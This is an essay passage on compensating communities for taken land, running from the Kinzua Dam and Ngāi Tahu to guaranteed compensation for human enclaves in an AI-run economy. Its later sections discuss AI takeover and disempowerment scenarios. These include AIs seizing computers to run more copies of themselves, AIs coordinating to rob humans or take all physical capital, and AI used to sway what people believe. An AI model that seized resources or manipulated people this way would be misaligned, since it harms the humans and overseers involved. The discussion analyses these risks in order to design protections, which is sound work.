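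The results seem to have been better. In *The Allegany Senecas and Kinzua Dam* (1998), the anthropologist Joy Bilharz studied the effects over two generations and found that the move was devastating at first, but that many Seneca later built new social networks, improved their schooling and became more active in politics. Scholarships probably helped, as did the long fight against the dam, which gave younger people political experience. Her evidence isn't enough to separate the effects of the two.

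Older people may have suffered most. Seneca quoted in EHN's *The complicated history of the Kinzua Dam* say that many elders died of broken hearts after the Army burned their homes, and that the language nearly stopped passing to children. Nobody appears to have compared death rates before and after, so the claim that grief killed them rests on family accounts. But a scholarship fund can't replace the knowledge lost when elders die or stop teaching.

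The 1964 act that paid the Seneca also threatened their self-government. It told the Interior Secretary to prepare a plan for ending federal supervision of the Seneca, the same policy that had dissolved the Klamath reservation. Congress never carried out the plan. The Seneca government survived and still has to deal with the Army as a neighbor. SNI News (2026) reports that the two signed an agreement on how to consult each other, after a Seneca official complained that the Army often made decisions within days, before Seneca leaders could respond.

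### Cernea's eight risks

The sociologist Michael Cernea, who worked for decades at the World Bank, thought that the troubles of displaced people were predictable. In *The Risks and Reconstruction Model for Resettling Displaced Populations* (1997), he listed eight ways in which displacement makes people poorer:

- landlessness
- joblessness
- homelessness
- marginalization, or a fall in economic and social standing
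- food insecurity
- more illness and death
- loss of access to common property, such as forests and pastures
- social disarticulation, or the breaking up of networks through which people help each other

Planners are supposed to use the list to check which risks apply before a project, and then to plan a remedy for each, such as land for the landless and jobs for the jobless. Most of the eight risks materialized at Fort Berthold, but a market appraisal would include only the first few losses on the list.

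Cernea argued in later work that cash alone cannot deal with these risks. Appraisals leave out common property and people without formal title. Payments arrive late, and poor households may have to spend the money on debts or food. When many families look for land at once, its price also goes up. If each family receives $10,000, enough for 50 acres at $200 an acre, and their demand raises the price to $300, each can buy only about 33 acres. Even perfect compensation would only restore what people had, while others around them gained from the project. Cernea therefore wanted displaced people to receive investment and a share of the project's benefits on top of compensation.

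The record of large dams mostly supports his pessimism. For *The Future of Large Dams* (2005), the anthropologist Thayer Scudder examined 50 dams and found enough information to judge living standards in 44 cases. Most of the displaced people became worse off in 36 cases, recovered their earlier living standards in 5 and improved them in 3. But many of the governments involved had offered land, often of poor quality, so the survey is better evidence against forced displacement than against cash compensation.

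Some evidence favors cash. In 2013, Fujikura and Nakayama compared land and cash schemes in five countries and argued that replacement farmland is not always the better choice, partly because the children of resettled farmers often don't want to farm. Reviews of cash aid to poor households also find that recipients rarely spend more on alcohol or tobacco, which undermines the old claim that people will waste the money.

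One of the best studies of regular cash payments concerns the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina, which began sharing casino profits equally among its members in 1996. Researchers were already following local children, Cherokee and non-Cherokee, so they could compare the two groups before and after the payments began. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee et al., 2010) found that an extra $4,000 a year for the poorest households led to about one more year of schooling by age 21. But the Cherokee kept their land and government while receiving this money, whereas compensation for a dam is meant to replace what a community loses. So although the study is good evidence that poor families use cash well, it is weak evidence that cash can replace a territory.

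Cernea's list of eight risks is mainly about households and does not include the loss of a community's own government. A resettlement program could avoid all eight by giving every family a good farm, a job and its old neighbors, and still leave the families living under another people's laws.

### Land purchases in Maine

Payment has worked better where it helped a community get land. In the 1970s the Passamaquoddy and Penobscot claimed almost two-thirds of Maine, because Massachusetts and later Maine had acquired the land without the consent of Congress, which federal law had required since 1790. The claim put so many land titles in doubt that towns had trouble selling bonds, and this gave two small, poor tribes unusual bargaining power.

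In the 1980 settlement, the tribes gave up their claim in exchange for $81.5 million. About $54.5 million was for buying land, including a small share for the Houlton Band of Maliseets. The other $27 million went into a trust fund for the two larger tribes. Each of these two tribes could add as much as 150,000 acres of purchased land to its protected territory, and timber companies were willing to sell. The two tribes soon owned well over 200,000 acres between them. The Passamaquoddy also bought a blueberry farm and a cement plant, and sold the plant five years later for several times what they had paid.

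The money bought land that the tribes could only partly govern. The settlement generally treats them like Maine towns, subject to state law except in "internal tribal matters," and many federal laws that help other tribes don't apply there. In 2022 Joseph Kalt and colleagues at Harvard reported that income per person on Maine's reservations had grown by 9 percent since 1989, compared with 61 percent for tribes elsewhere in the lower 48 states. They attributed the gap to the limits on tribal authority. Its size is uncertain, because the populations are small and many tribes elsewhere had casinos, which the Maine tribes could not open. But the right to open casinos also depends on jurisdiction, and Kalt and his colleagues are probably right that the tribes would have done better with the same land and more power over it.

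### Ngāi Tahu

Between 1844 and 1864, the British Crown bought almost all of New Zealand's South Island from Ngāi Tahu, the island's main Māori people. According to Wishart, it paid £14,750 for about 34.5 million acres, or about a tenth of a penny an acre. Ngāi Tahu spent more than a century petitioning for redress. The Waitangi Tribunal, created in 1975, could at first consider only new breaches of the Crown's 1840 treaty with the Māori, but from 1985 it could consider breaches dating back to 1840. Unlike the Indian Claims Commission, it could recommend returning land.

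Ngāi Tahu's 1998 settlement with the Crown was worth NZ$170 million, perhaps 1 or 2 percent of what the tribe's advisers thought it had lost. It also included an apology, fishing and place-name provisions, and a right of first refusal on surplus Crown land. A "relativity" clause entitled the tribe to about 16 percent of whatever the Crown spent on all such settlements beyond NZ$1 billion, measured in 1994 dollars.

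By the early 2020s the tribe's commercial arm had net assets of more than NZ$1.5 billion in property, farming, fishing and tourism. Much of this growth came from investment, but the Crown also paid hundreds of millions of dollars more under the relativity clause. A tribal body owns the companies and spends part of the profits on education, language and a savings plan that adds to members' own deposits.

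The Ngāi Tahu settlement may be the most successful payment to an Indigenous people anywhere, measured by livelihood and continuity. It did much less for self-government over a place. Ngāi Tahu is a major landowner with a legal role in some environmental decisions, but it can't police or tax the South Island. The settlement is also famous partly because it succeeded. Waikato-Tainui, another Māori group, settled for the same sum in 1995 and lost a good deal of money on early investments, including a rugby league team, before it recovered.

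### Buying back divided land

Allotted parcels with many heirs are hard to lease or build on because so many people have to consent. Elouise Cobell, a Blackfeet banker, sued the Interior Department in 1996 for mismanaging the income from such land. The case settled for $3.4 billion, including $1.9 billion to buy shares in divided parcels and transfer them to tribes.

The buy-back program ran until 2022. It offered individual owners market value, and they were free to refuse. Owners received about $1.7 billion, and tribes gained the equivalent of nearly 3 million acres.

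This was a household-by-household buyout, like the one in Cheshire, except that the buyer was acting for the community. Each sale by a co-owner strengthened the tribe by bringing it closer to controlling the whole parcel, whereas each sale in Cheshire had weakened the village. Sellers got cash and kept their tribal membership. The program did not stop the parcels that remain in private hands from being divided further.

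Control of land also affects what a tribe can do with its other assets, such as water. *Paper Water, Wet Water, and the Recognition of Indigenous Property Rights* finds that settlements of tribal water rights increased farmed land on reservations by 8.7 percent, but that many tribes use only a fraction of their water, partly because of constraints on how they hold their land.

### Why these payments did better

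In Maine, New Zealand and the buy-back program, a continuing body controlled the main asset. No such body did at Klamath, where most members took their shares in cash. The Seneca scholarship fund is a smaller example of collective control, since it could help people who were children when the dam was built.

Suitable land was also for sale. Timber companies in Maine owned huge tracts that they did not hold sacred, the Crown had surplus property, and people who owned a tiny share of a pasture often had little use for it. At Fort Berthold there was no comparable valley to buy. The availability of land may matter more than the quality of management.

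Each community also had a government that could hold property before the money came. Ngāi Tahu got a modern legal structure in 1996, two years before its settlement. A group that has to create its institutions while dividing a large sum is in a much worse position.

The comparison with the dams is somewhat unfair, however. Ngāi Tahu and the Maine tribes had lost their land generations earlier, so the money was almost entirely a gain, while Fort Berthold received its first payment just before the water rose. The later cases show that a community can use money to rebuild, but not that the sum Ngāi Tahu received in 1998 would have been fair compensation for land its people were still living on.

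### Alternatives to a lump sum

A taker can pay in several forms, and each preserves something different:

| Form of payment | Self-government over the place | Livelihood | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum | Ends with the land | Depends on investment and who controls it | Members divide or lose the money |
| Replacement land with jurisdiction | Continues somewhere else | Continues if the land is as good | No equivalent exists |
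| Lease with return of the land | Can continue, and revives fully at the end | Rent | The land comes back ruined, or never |
| Royalty | Depends on who owns the land | Rises and falls with output | The mine or plant closes |
| Shares in the project | Usually ends with the land | Dividends | The project fails |

None of these restores the power to refuse if the state imposes it. A forced lease is still a taking.

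Leases are underrated because a community that leases its land can renegotiate bad terms when the lease expires. The city of Salamanca, New York, stands on the Seneca reservation that the Kinzua reservoir partly flooded. Its residents held 99-year leases that ran out in 1991, some at rents of a few dollars a year. Because the Seneca had never sold the land, the residents had to negotiate new leases with them, and Congress and the state paid the Seneca $60 million for the decades of low rent. The old leases had cost the Seneca a great deal of money, but they could eventually correct the terms, which they cannot do for the land taken for Kinzua.

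A dam doesn't have to mean permanently losing control either. On the Flathead Reservation in Montana, a power company paid the Confederated Salish and Kootenai Tribes rent for a dam site. Under a 1985 license, the rent started at $9 million a year, and the tribes had an option to buy the dam. They bought it in 2015 for about $18 million. By contrast, when the Seneca were applying to run the 450-megawatt power project at Kinzua in 2010, they complained that companies had run it for 40 years without compensating them (Buffalo's Fire, *Seneca Nation Seeks Kinzua Hydro License*, 2010).

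Leases only work for uses that leave something to return. Nobody can return a valley in its old condition after flooding it for 99 years, but the community would still own the dam site and collect the rent.

Royalties give a community part of a resource's actual value. NANA, a corporation owned by Iñupiat people of northwest Alaska, owns the land at the region's Red Dog zinc mine. NANA's share of net proceeds started at 25 percent in 2007 and rises by 5 percentage points every five years until it reaches 50 percent. NANA could get these terms because it owned the land and could say no. Its income from the mine will end when the ore runs out, so a community in this position has to save part of the royalty.

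The most ambitious form of compensation is a share of the taker's gain, which Lehavi and Licht (2007) propose in *Eminent Domain, Inc*. The state could still condemn land for large commercial projects, but it would put the land and the project into a special corporation. Each owner could choose between market value in cash and a proportional stake in the corporation.

Say 100 owners have lots worth $100,000 each, and the combined site would be worth $30 million if the project succeeds. An owner could take $100,000 or a 1 percent stake that might be worth $300,000. If the stake has an even chance of ending up worthless, it is worth $150,000 on average. A rich owner would probably take the stake, but a family that needs a house next month can't.

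In the *Kelo* dispute, the city of New London eventually settled with its last opponents at high prices. Susette Kelo got $442,155, more than $319,000 above her home's appraised value in 2000. Owners who had sold earlier complained that the city had rewarded people for holding out. Shares in the redevelopment would have treated all the owners alike, but the redevelopment never happened, so Kelo was much better off with cash.

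A community that owns part of a project also risks losing money on it. The Nisichawayasihk Cree Nation in Manitoba became a one-third partner in the Wuskwatim dam, which then lost money for years because electricity prices were low. A minority stake also gives a community little control. For a protected community, shares are best as an addition to land or secure income, so that a bad project can't leave it with nothing. They are also best held by the community as a whole, so that it can't lose them through sales by a few members.

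### When a land swap is the problem

Money is a poor replacement for land, and tribes often ask for land as compensation. ICT reported that Standing Rock's chairman wanted about 19,000 acres of unused Army land, as well as more money, for what the tribe lost to the Oahe Dam. But two disputes in 2026 show that people can object to a land exchange as strongly as to cash.

The people of King Cove, Alaska, have long wanted a gravel road through the Izembek National Wildlife Refuge to the airport at Cold Bay, which they say would let them get medical help in bad winters (Richards, 2026, *Judge rejects Alaska land swap that would allow road through wildlife refuge*). In 2025 the Interior Department agreed to give the King Cove Corporation, which belongs to Alaska Native shareholders, about 490 acres in the refuge for more than 1,700 acres elsewhere. Congress created the system of such corporations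 in 1971, when it extinguished Native land claims across the state in return for 44 million acres and almost $1 billion.

Other Native communities opposed the deal. Hooper Bay, Paimiut and Chevak, villages hundreds of miles to the north, went to court because they hunt geese that depend on the refuge. "Our community depends on the brant and emperor geese," Hooper Bay's chief said in *Alaska Victory* (2026), a statement from the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group that sued alongside them. Native News Online's *Federal Court Vacates Izembek Land Exchange, Citing Violations of Federal Law* (2026) reported that a federal judge canceled the exchange on August 18 for violating several federal laws. By the time the corporation appealed in November, work on the first 2.8 miles of the road had begun, according to Reuther's *Native corporation files appeal to reverse decision blocking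 construction of King Cove* (2026).

The refuge would have gained more than three acres for every acre it gave up, but that ratio does not measure the effects on emergency medical transport or geese. The people most affected on each side were Native communities, and one community could not consent on behalf of the others.

The J.R. Simplot Company wants 719 acres of federal land next to its fertilizer plant near Pocatello, Idaho, so that it can store more industrial waste. It would give the government other land in return, but the Shoshone-Bannock Tribes were not offered any. The tribes ceded the 719 acres in an agreement that Congress approved in 1900, and kept rights there, including hunting and grazing, for as long as the land stays in the public domain. Those rights would end if Simplot became the owner, so the tribes would lose the use of land close to their reservation, while the government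 would still have about as much land as before.

Courts have blocked the exchange because of the tribes' treaty rights. A short passage in a 1,562-page defense bill would now push it through, according to the Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho's Shoshone-Bannock Tribes push back against BLM, Simplot land swap* (2026). Simplot says the expansion matters for food security. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Congress Urged to Reject Idaho Toxic Waste Dump Land Exchange* (2026) reports that nearly 100 organizations have asked Congress to drop the provision.

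If the bill passes, the tribes may be able to claim money, since the Supreme Court suggested in 1968 that the United States owes compensation when it ends treaty hunting rights. Donna Thompson, who chairs their governing council, wants senators to remove the provision and hasn't asked for compensation.

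## Guaranteed compensation for human enclaves in an economy run by AI

Buyers and sellers in today's land disputes still need each other as workers, customers and voters, even when the land is for a data center. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) examines what happens when that need disappears.

About 60 percent of US output goes to pay workers, and consumers buy about 70 percent of it, so most firms have to please people. Governments depend on people for taxes and soldiers. If AI systems replaced most workers, firms and governments would depend less on people, even if no AI broke a law. AI systems might then outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials. If they also used these resources more productively, there would be economic pressure to move them out of human use.

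Suppose a valley yields a village $2 million a year in crops and would yield a computing company $200 million. The company would gain $198 million a year even after replacing the village's crop income, so it has a reason to lobby against the rule that protects the village.

### The zones of AI 2040

In July 2026 a detailed plan for avoiding the worst of this future appeared. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation and not a forecast. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, an essay by a reader, quotes the plan's description of the world in 2036, which has three kinds of territory:

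- industrial special economic zones, with giant strip mines and city-sized factories full of robots and empty of people
- arcologies, which are tall complexes of homes and shops surrounded by nature, built where zoning rules cannot block them
- historic and nature preserves, which cover the other 99 percent of the world and include Paris and New York, looking much as they did in 2025

In the essay's scenario, most of the robot economy is moving into space, and one of "your relatives" on Earth has received a huge sum for giving up land in an economic zone. The essay raises the questions of what happens to "hold-outs," whether people would live in the preserves, and who decides whose neighborhood becomes a warehouse.

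Protecting 99 percent of the world's land would be a major success for conservation, but any particular village could still be in the other 1 percent, an area about twice the size of Texas. People already live in many of the places with good ports, rivers and power lines. A payment that satisfied one resident might not satisfy another.

### Why AIs might respect human property

A growing group of writers thinks AIs would leave human property alone if they owned property themselves. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, starts with Alaska, where everything outside federal ownership is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide the money. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because every other owner would fear being next, and people who expect to be robbed stop working and investing. Assadi told Filan in the interview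 *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that industrial output fell by 80 percent when the Bolsheviks seized Russia's land and factories. AIs that owned shares or land would have the same reason to fear a general loss of confidence, even if humans did no work and lived on rent.

Assadi reads the history of American Indians, an apparent counterexample, as a mistake by the United States. Thomas Jefferson's policy was to get tribes to take up modern farming, which needed perhaps a tenth of their land, and to acquire the rest. Andrew Jackson broke the government's promises and removed the Cherokee and others to what is now Oklahoma. Tribes farther west then had little reason to trust an American offer, and Assadi thinks this made the later wars worse and more expensive.

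*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) relies on trade to keep humans and AIs from attacking each other. It models them as two players who each choose whether to attack. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, so each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The law can change this by letting AIs own property and make enforceable contracts. Humans could then give an AI computing power in return for a cancer treatment, and both would be better off. Over many years, the gains from such deals would exceed what either side could win by attacking.

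This requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think human labor may stay worth buying for longer than most people expect, because of comparative advantage. An AI that could earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs might pay a person $50 an hour to inspect pipes, even if it could inspect them better itself. The argument fails if another copy of the AI costs $10 an hour to run, since the copy would inspect the pipes instead.

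The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares future humans to retirees. An American with a six-figure salary pays roughly a fifth of it to support old people, mostly strangers, because paying is easier than breaking the law or emigrating. AIs might support humans for the same reason, if the tax were far below 99 percent. Patel thinks humans should make this arrangement early, while they still own the computers, factories and power contracts that AI companies want to use.

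### What the critics answer

Filan doubts that AIs would identify with the humans they robbed. AIs could divide the world into those who produce something and those who do not, and most AIs would be on the productive side. Assadi answers that today's best AI will one day be obsolete too, and will not want a rule that lets others dispossess the obsolete. This answer is good if AIs keep improving and older ones keep their savings, but weaker if AIs can upgrade themselves indefinitely. Filan also points out that AIs have more to gain from theft than Americans would from theft in Alaska, because an AI that seizes computers can run more copies of itself on them.

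A single seizure can also start the breakdown of a property system. Filan imagined each AI having a 0.5 percent chance of seizing some human property, after which others would see less reason to hold back. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would seize property is about 63 percent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning but hoped that AIs would police each other.

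A reader's reply to Patel may be the most serious objection. The reader argued that retirees vote, and that groups that lose all their economic power, such as the European aristocracy, have rarely kept their political power. Older people also keep the support of their children, who expect to grow old themselves, whereas no AI expects to become human.

Assadi accepts that the argument fails if a single AI becomes powerful enough to need nobody else, or if AIs coordinate well enough to rob humans without alarming one another. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes such an outcome, in which AI systems take all physical capital and set human incomes as they like, perhaps at zero. Its survey of policies assumes that humanity avoids this. A guarantee of compensation has to assume the same, because nobody can collect from a taker that ignores the law.

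### Confiscation and paid takings

Now suppose that the defenders of property rights are correct. Would their arguments also protect an enclave from a taking that came with full payment? These writers are mainly concerned with theft and violence, so the following argument is an inference from their work and not a position they have defended:

1. AIs respect human property because confiscation would frighten other owners and stop them from investing.
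2. A taking at a known and generous price frightens other owners much less.
3. So an AI could accept the whole argument against confiscation and still support the paid taking of human land.

The United States is good evidence for the premise about fear, because it has secure property and deep capital markets even though its governments can condemn almost any private parcel. Alaska is an especially awkward example for Assadi, because no economic collapse followed when the Supreme Court denied the Tee-Hit-Tons any payment, or when Congress later paid to extinguish Native land claims across the state. Other owners could stay calm because the Court's ruling applied only to aboriginal title and did not threaten their own deeds. AIs might similarly accept a rule that applied only to land reserved for humans.

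Trade does not protect places either, because an AI company that wants to hire people or sell them medicine can do so after they have moved to an arcology. Taxpayers who support a retiree have not promised that the retiree can stay in the same house.

Thompson's *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) models a selfish superintelligence that chooses between buying zinc from humans and stealing it. It buys if humans can credibly punish theft. If they cannot, it may still limit what it takes because they could flee to a rival AI or stop producing for it, or because it wants a share of what they will produce later. These reasons for restraint do not directly protect land, because residents who flee leave it behind and the land exists without their work. The threat of punishment can protect land directly, but there is little reason to punish a taker who has paid the legal price.

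Assadi came close to agreeing when Filan asked about Jefferson's plan, calling it a "semi-coerced sale" that would have left each tribe in "a sort of enclave". He thought it economically rational though not necessarily just. The coercion could involve debt. Jefferson wrote in an 1803 letter that he would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt at government trading posts, because they would then give up land to pay. Even for the removal of the Cherokee, an 1835 treaty promised them $5 million and land in the west, although the small faction that signed it had no authority from the Cherokee government.

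AIs might have selfish reasons to oppose some paid takings. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers it needs to exist. This ownership would be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity, so no payment would justify taking either. AIs with such protection would find it harder to justify making a human community accept money for the place it depends on. But they could easily accept a rule that protected minds and bodies absolutely and left all land open to paid takings.

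### The guarantee as an option

A liability rule gives outsiders an option on the enclave's land that never expires. They have the right to buy the land at a set price but no duty to do so. They pay nothing for this option, whereas a developer who wants a year to decide whether to buy a farm normally pays the farmer for one.

Suppose the residents value their land at 100, meaning that they would sell for anything more. Their constitution guarantees them 200 if anyone takes it. Outsiders could get only 20 from the land today, so the enclave looks very safe. But the land's value to outsiders grows by 30 percent a year. Taking it starts to pay when

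20 × 1.3ᵗ = 200,

which gives t = ln 10 / ln 1.3, or about 8.8 years. Doubling the guarantee to 400 delays this by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Every further doubling buys only another 2.6 years. To keep the land safe for a century at this rate of growth, the guarantee would have to be about 25 billion times as high.

The residents in this example do not lose money, because they get 200 for land they value at 100. They would have sold voluntarily from about year six, when the land became worth more than 100 to outsiders. Part of what they lose is bargaining power. By year 15 the land is worth about 1,020 to outsiders, and residents with a veto could ask for most of that.

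The residents' valuation may also rise, since people usually want more for their homes as they get richer. If it grows by 10 percent a year, it reaches 231 by the time the taking is profitable. The guarantee was twice what they would have accepted when they negotiated it, but it would then leave them worse off than keeping the land.

The option can do damage before anyone uses it. In year six, nobody would open a bakery that needs ten years to recover its costs. Young families might leave early, and each departure would give the others another reason to go, as in the tipping village.

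### Changing the assumptions

Everything depends on the growth rate:

| Annual growth in the land's value to outsiders | Taking at 200 pays after | Delay from doubling the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 78 years | 23 years |
| 10 percent | 24 years | 7.3 years |
| 30 percent | 8.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 70 percent | 4.3 years | 1.3 years |

At 3 percent, a generous guarantee protects a community for about three generations, longer than many treaties have lasted. The 70 percent row corresponds to *AI 2040*. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement quoted a footnote in which world output grows roughly 200 times during the 2030s, or about 70 percent a year. But land values need not grow as fast as output, and there might be very little demand for land if the economy uses it more efficiently.

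According to one comment on *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, even early superintelligence would need at most 1 percent of the planet's surface, and probably between 0.0001 and 0.1 percent. If so, most enclaves are safe at almost any compensation price. Nobody would pay 200 for a village if equally good empty desert cost 30, or if the village's value to outsiders leveled off at 150.

Abundant land is the best reason to think that a payment guarantee could work, but it protects the average enclave better than an unusual one. The Great Plains had plenty of land in 1874, but prospectors still went to the Black Hills for the gold. An enclave with a rare mineral, a cold river or the only route for a power line could be worth taking even if land is abundant.

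A better formula could also help, depending on its terms. Suppose residents get 200 plus half of any value above 200. In year 15 they would receive about 610. This formula would not delay the taking, which would still be profitable from year 8.8 because outsiders keep the other half.

If the guarantee grows by 20 percent a year while outsiders' value grows by 30 percent, the taking becomes profitable only after about 29 years. If both grow at the same rate, it never does. A guarantee worth 110 percent of the taker's gain would also amount to a veto, because the taker would always lose money. This would work only as long as somebody could measure the gain correctly.

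### Who sets the price and who pays

Measuring the gain would be hard, since the taker knows more about its plans than anyone else. A company that had found a mineral under the village could claim it wanted the land for a warehouse. AI appraisers might help by interviewing every resident and estimating what each would accept, which no court can afford to do now. But a buyer with the same tool could offer each household barely more than its minimum and keep nearly all the gain.

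Who appraises the property matters even more than the method. The Sioux depended on the government that had taken their land both for permission to sue and to hold their award. An enclave could similarly depend on the courts of an outside government that relied on taxes from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. A state that needed neither might keep the formal right to compensation but gradually reinterpret "full value".

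Requiring payment before residents have to move would help, but a fund they already controlled would be safer, because they could collect from it without winning a lawsuit. Such a fund would deter a taking only if the taker also had to pay the full price. For example, a fund that the state had filled years earlier would protect the residents from poverty, but it would not discourage a company that could take their land without paying.

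The law that sets the price also needs protection. If officials can change the guarantee by ordinary statute, a company that would gain 1,000 from the land can spend up to 800 on lobbying to avoid a payment of 800. Requiring several independent governments to approve any change would make lobbying more expensive, although they might all want the same tax revenue.

### Whether the money still buys equal land

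A payment preserves more of a community if the community can buy another place with it. It is not obvious that AI would make land more expensive. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with goods that automation makes cheap and a good such as land whose supply is fixed. In the simplest version,

total land rent = (β/γ) × (M − spending on automated goods).

M is the total amount of other resources, and β/γ measures how much people want land compared with using those resources directly. Suppose M is 100 and β/γ is 1. If people soon have all the automated goods they want and cut their spending on them from 50 to 30, land rent rises from 50 to 70. If low prices lead people to buy so much more that their spending rises from 50 to 60, rent falls to 40.

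So cheap AI products could raise or lower the price of a home. But the model treats land only as something people consume, not as a site for factories or solar panels, so it leaves out the demand that worries Kulveit and colleagues, which would push the price up.

Wealthy humans could also push up the price of land. Buying Into the Singularity's *How We Get Through the Singularity Without Losing Control* describes the dividend each citizen would receive under *AI 2040*, which starts at $1 million a year and reaches $10 million by 2040. If everyone's income rose tenfold and the number of lakeside valleys stayed the same, the price of a valley would probably rise about tenfold. An award set at the price of a valley in the plan's early years would then buy about a tenth of one. If land prices grew by 30 percent a year, an award paid three years late would buy less than half as much land.

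If many enclaves had the same guarantee, their land might become worth taking at about the same time. The displaced communities would then bid up the price of the remaining land, as Cernea warned displaced families would.

A replacement might also come without self-government. A large apartment in an arcology might be far more comfortable than an old farmhouse, but its owner would presumably live under the arcology's rules.

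### Income and control

Many proposals for the AI economy would give people money without land. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks them by how much control people get over the machines and companies that produce their income. With a basic income, people receive cash but have only the influence they already have as voters. In a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares on their behalf and can vote them. If citizens own shares themselves, they can vote and collect dividends even when the company moves abroad. In the strongest form of control, citizens would also have "kill switches" that could shut down or destroy equipment, much as workers can now stop production by striking.

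The difference matters if an enclave's neighbor wants to build a mine upstream. Residents with $10 million a year each could hire excellent lawyers. With voting shares, they could also oppose the mine from inside the company, but anyone with more shares could outvote them. If they controlled the power line to the mine, they could stop it from operating. That could save the river or invite an attack, and it would be far too drastic for ordinary disputes.

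Trammell and Ho think that people without economic power could keep their income. Rich countries already support many people who do little paid work, and a rich citizen who refuses to contribute faces a legal system that other taxpayers fund. But this arrangement lasts only while most of the powerful expect each other to keep paying, and Trammell and Ho note that a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could upset it.

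An enclave could get some control by owning land useful to the AI economy and leasing it for limited periods, as the Seneca did in Salamanca. But under a liability rule, a tenant who disliked the rent at renewal could condemn the land instead, so the enclave could never charge much more than the official price would justify.

### A payment that arrives or a veto that might not hold

If nobody can enforce either one, a veto may not protect a community better than a right to be paid. Salib and Goldstein argue that when a right only transfers something from the strong to the weak, a promise to respect it becomes less credible as it becomes more expensive to keep. They discuss human promises to AIs, but the same reasoning applies to AIs' promises to humans. In year 15 of the option model, respecting a veto could cost outsiders about 1,020, while respecting the right to payment would cost them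 200. A powerful state that kept only its less expensive promises might therefore ignore the veto but still pay compensation.

Suppose the payment of 200 has a 90 percent chance of arriving, so it is worth 180 on average, and a broken veto brings the residents nothing. The better choice depends on the residents:

- If they would accept no less than 500 for their land, the veto is worth more to them whenever it has better than a 36 percent chance of holding.
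- If they would accept anything over 100 but could use the veto to negotiate a price of about 560, it is worth more whenever it has better than a 32 percent chance of holding.
- If they value the land at 100 and nobody will negotiate, they are better off with the payment even if the veto is certain to hold.

Residents who think no sum is enough may value a small chance of keeping their enclave more than any payment. They might still want guaranteed compensation, because if they lose their homes they will need somewhere to live, whether or not they agreed to leave.

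Even a failed veto can help later, as the Sioux veto did when it failed to save the Black Hills but helped the tribes win interest on their award. Enclave residents would therefore benefit from a law that forbids taking their land without their consent and also makes anyone who takes it anyway owe a large penalty without getting clear title. Judges might gradually come to treat the penalty as a price. To prevent this, the law could say that collecting the money does not end the claim to the land. The Sioux leaders who refuse their award would presumably want this protection.

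The case for a veto is stronger when other powers have their own reasons to defend it. If many AIs and companies depend on similar vetoes, an attack on one enclave threatens them too, so Assadi's argument applies to forced purchases as well as theft. If only humans have vetoes, outsiders can abolish them without risking anything, and money the residents already hold is probably the safer protection.

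AI could also make consent easier to obtain. Kulveit and colleagues worry that it will give states and companies far more influence over what people believe. A buyer might then persuade a village to sell without threatening anyone. Slow decisions, independent advisers and a second vote a year later would help, but a veto protects a community only while its members can make up their own minds.

### Where the comparison with tribes fails

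The founders of a human enclave could know all this in advance. Most tribes made treaties in a language few of their members could read, while settlers were already arriving. Humans now write the laws and own the land, and Patel is right that this is a strong negotiating position. The founders could put money aside, index the guarantee and require several governments to agree before anyone changes it. But some tribes also negotiated from strength, and their treaties failed when the balance of power changed.

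AIs may also want different things than settlers did. A farming family in 1880 needed soil, water and a mild enough climate, so it competed for nearly the same land where tribes lived. A data center could stand in a desert or, if *AI 2040* is right, in orbit. Developers can also train AIs to care about human communities, whereas Congress could not choose the settlers' values. Assadi already prefers the values of most leading models to those of the average person. Nobody knows whether such values would survive many generations of AIs designed by other AIs.

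Other differences make the enclave's position worse. Native Americans could appeal to people who also had homes and children, and some of those people became allies, as Justice Black did for the Tuscaroras and President Nixon for Taos Pueblo. In 1924 Congress made all Native Americans citizens, and they could take jobs in the same economy as everyone else. People who lost an enclave might have no vote in the state that took it and no way to earn a living if the payment ran out.

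The Sioux kept their governments and could hire new lawyers while they waited for their award. In the option model, an enclave goes from worthless to worth taking in less than nine years. If a court took as long as the Indian Claims Commission did, all the enclaves would be gone before it finished hearing its first case.
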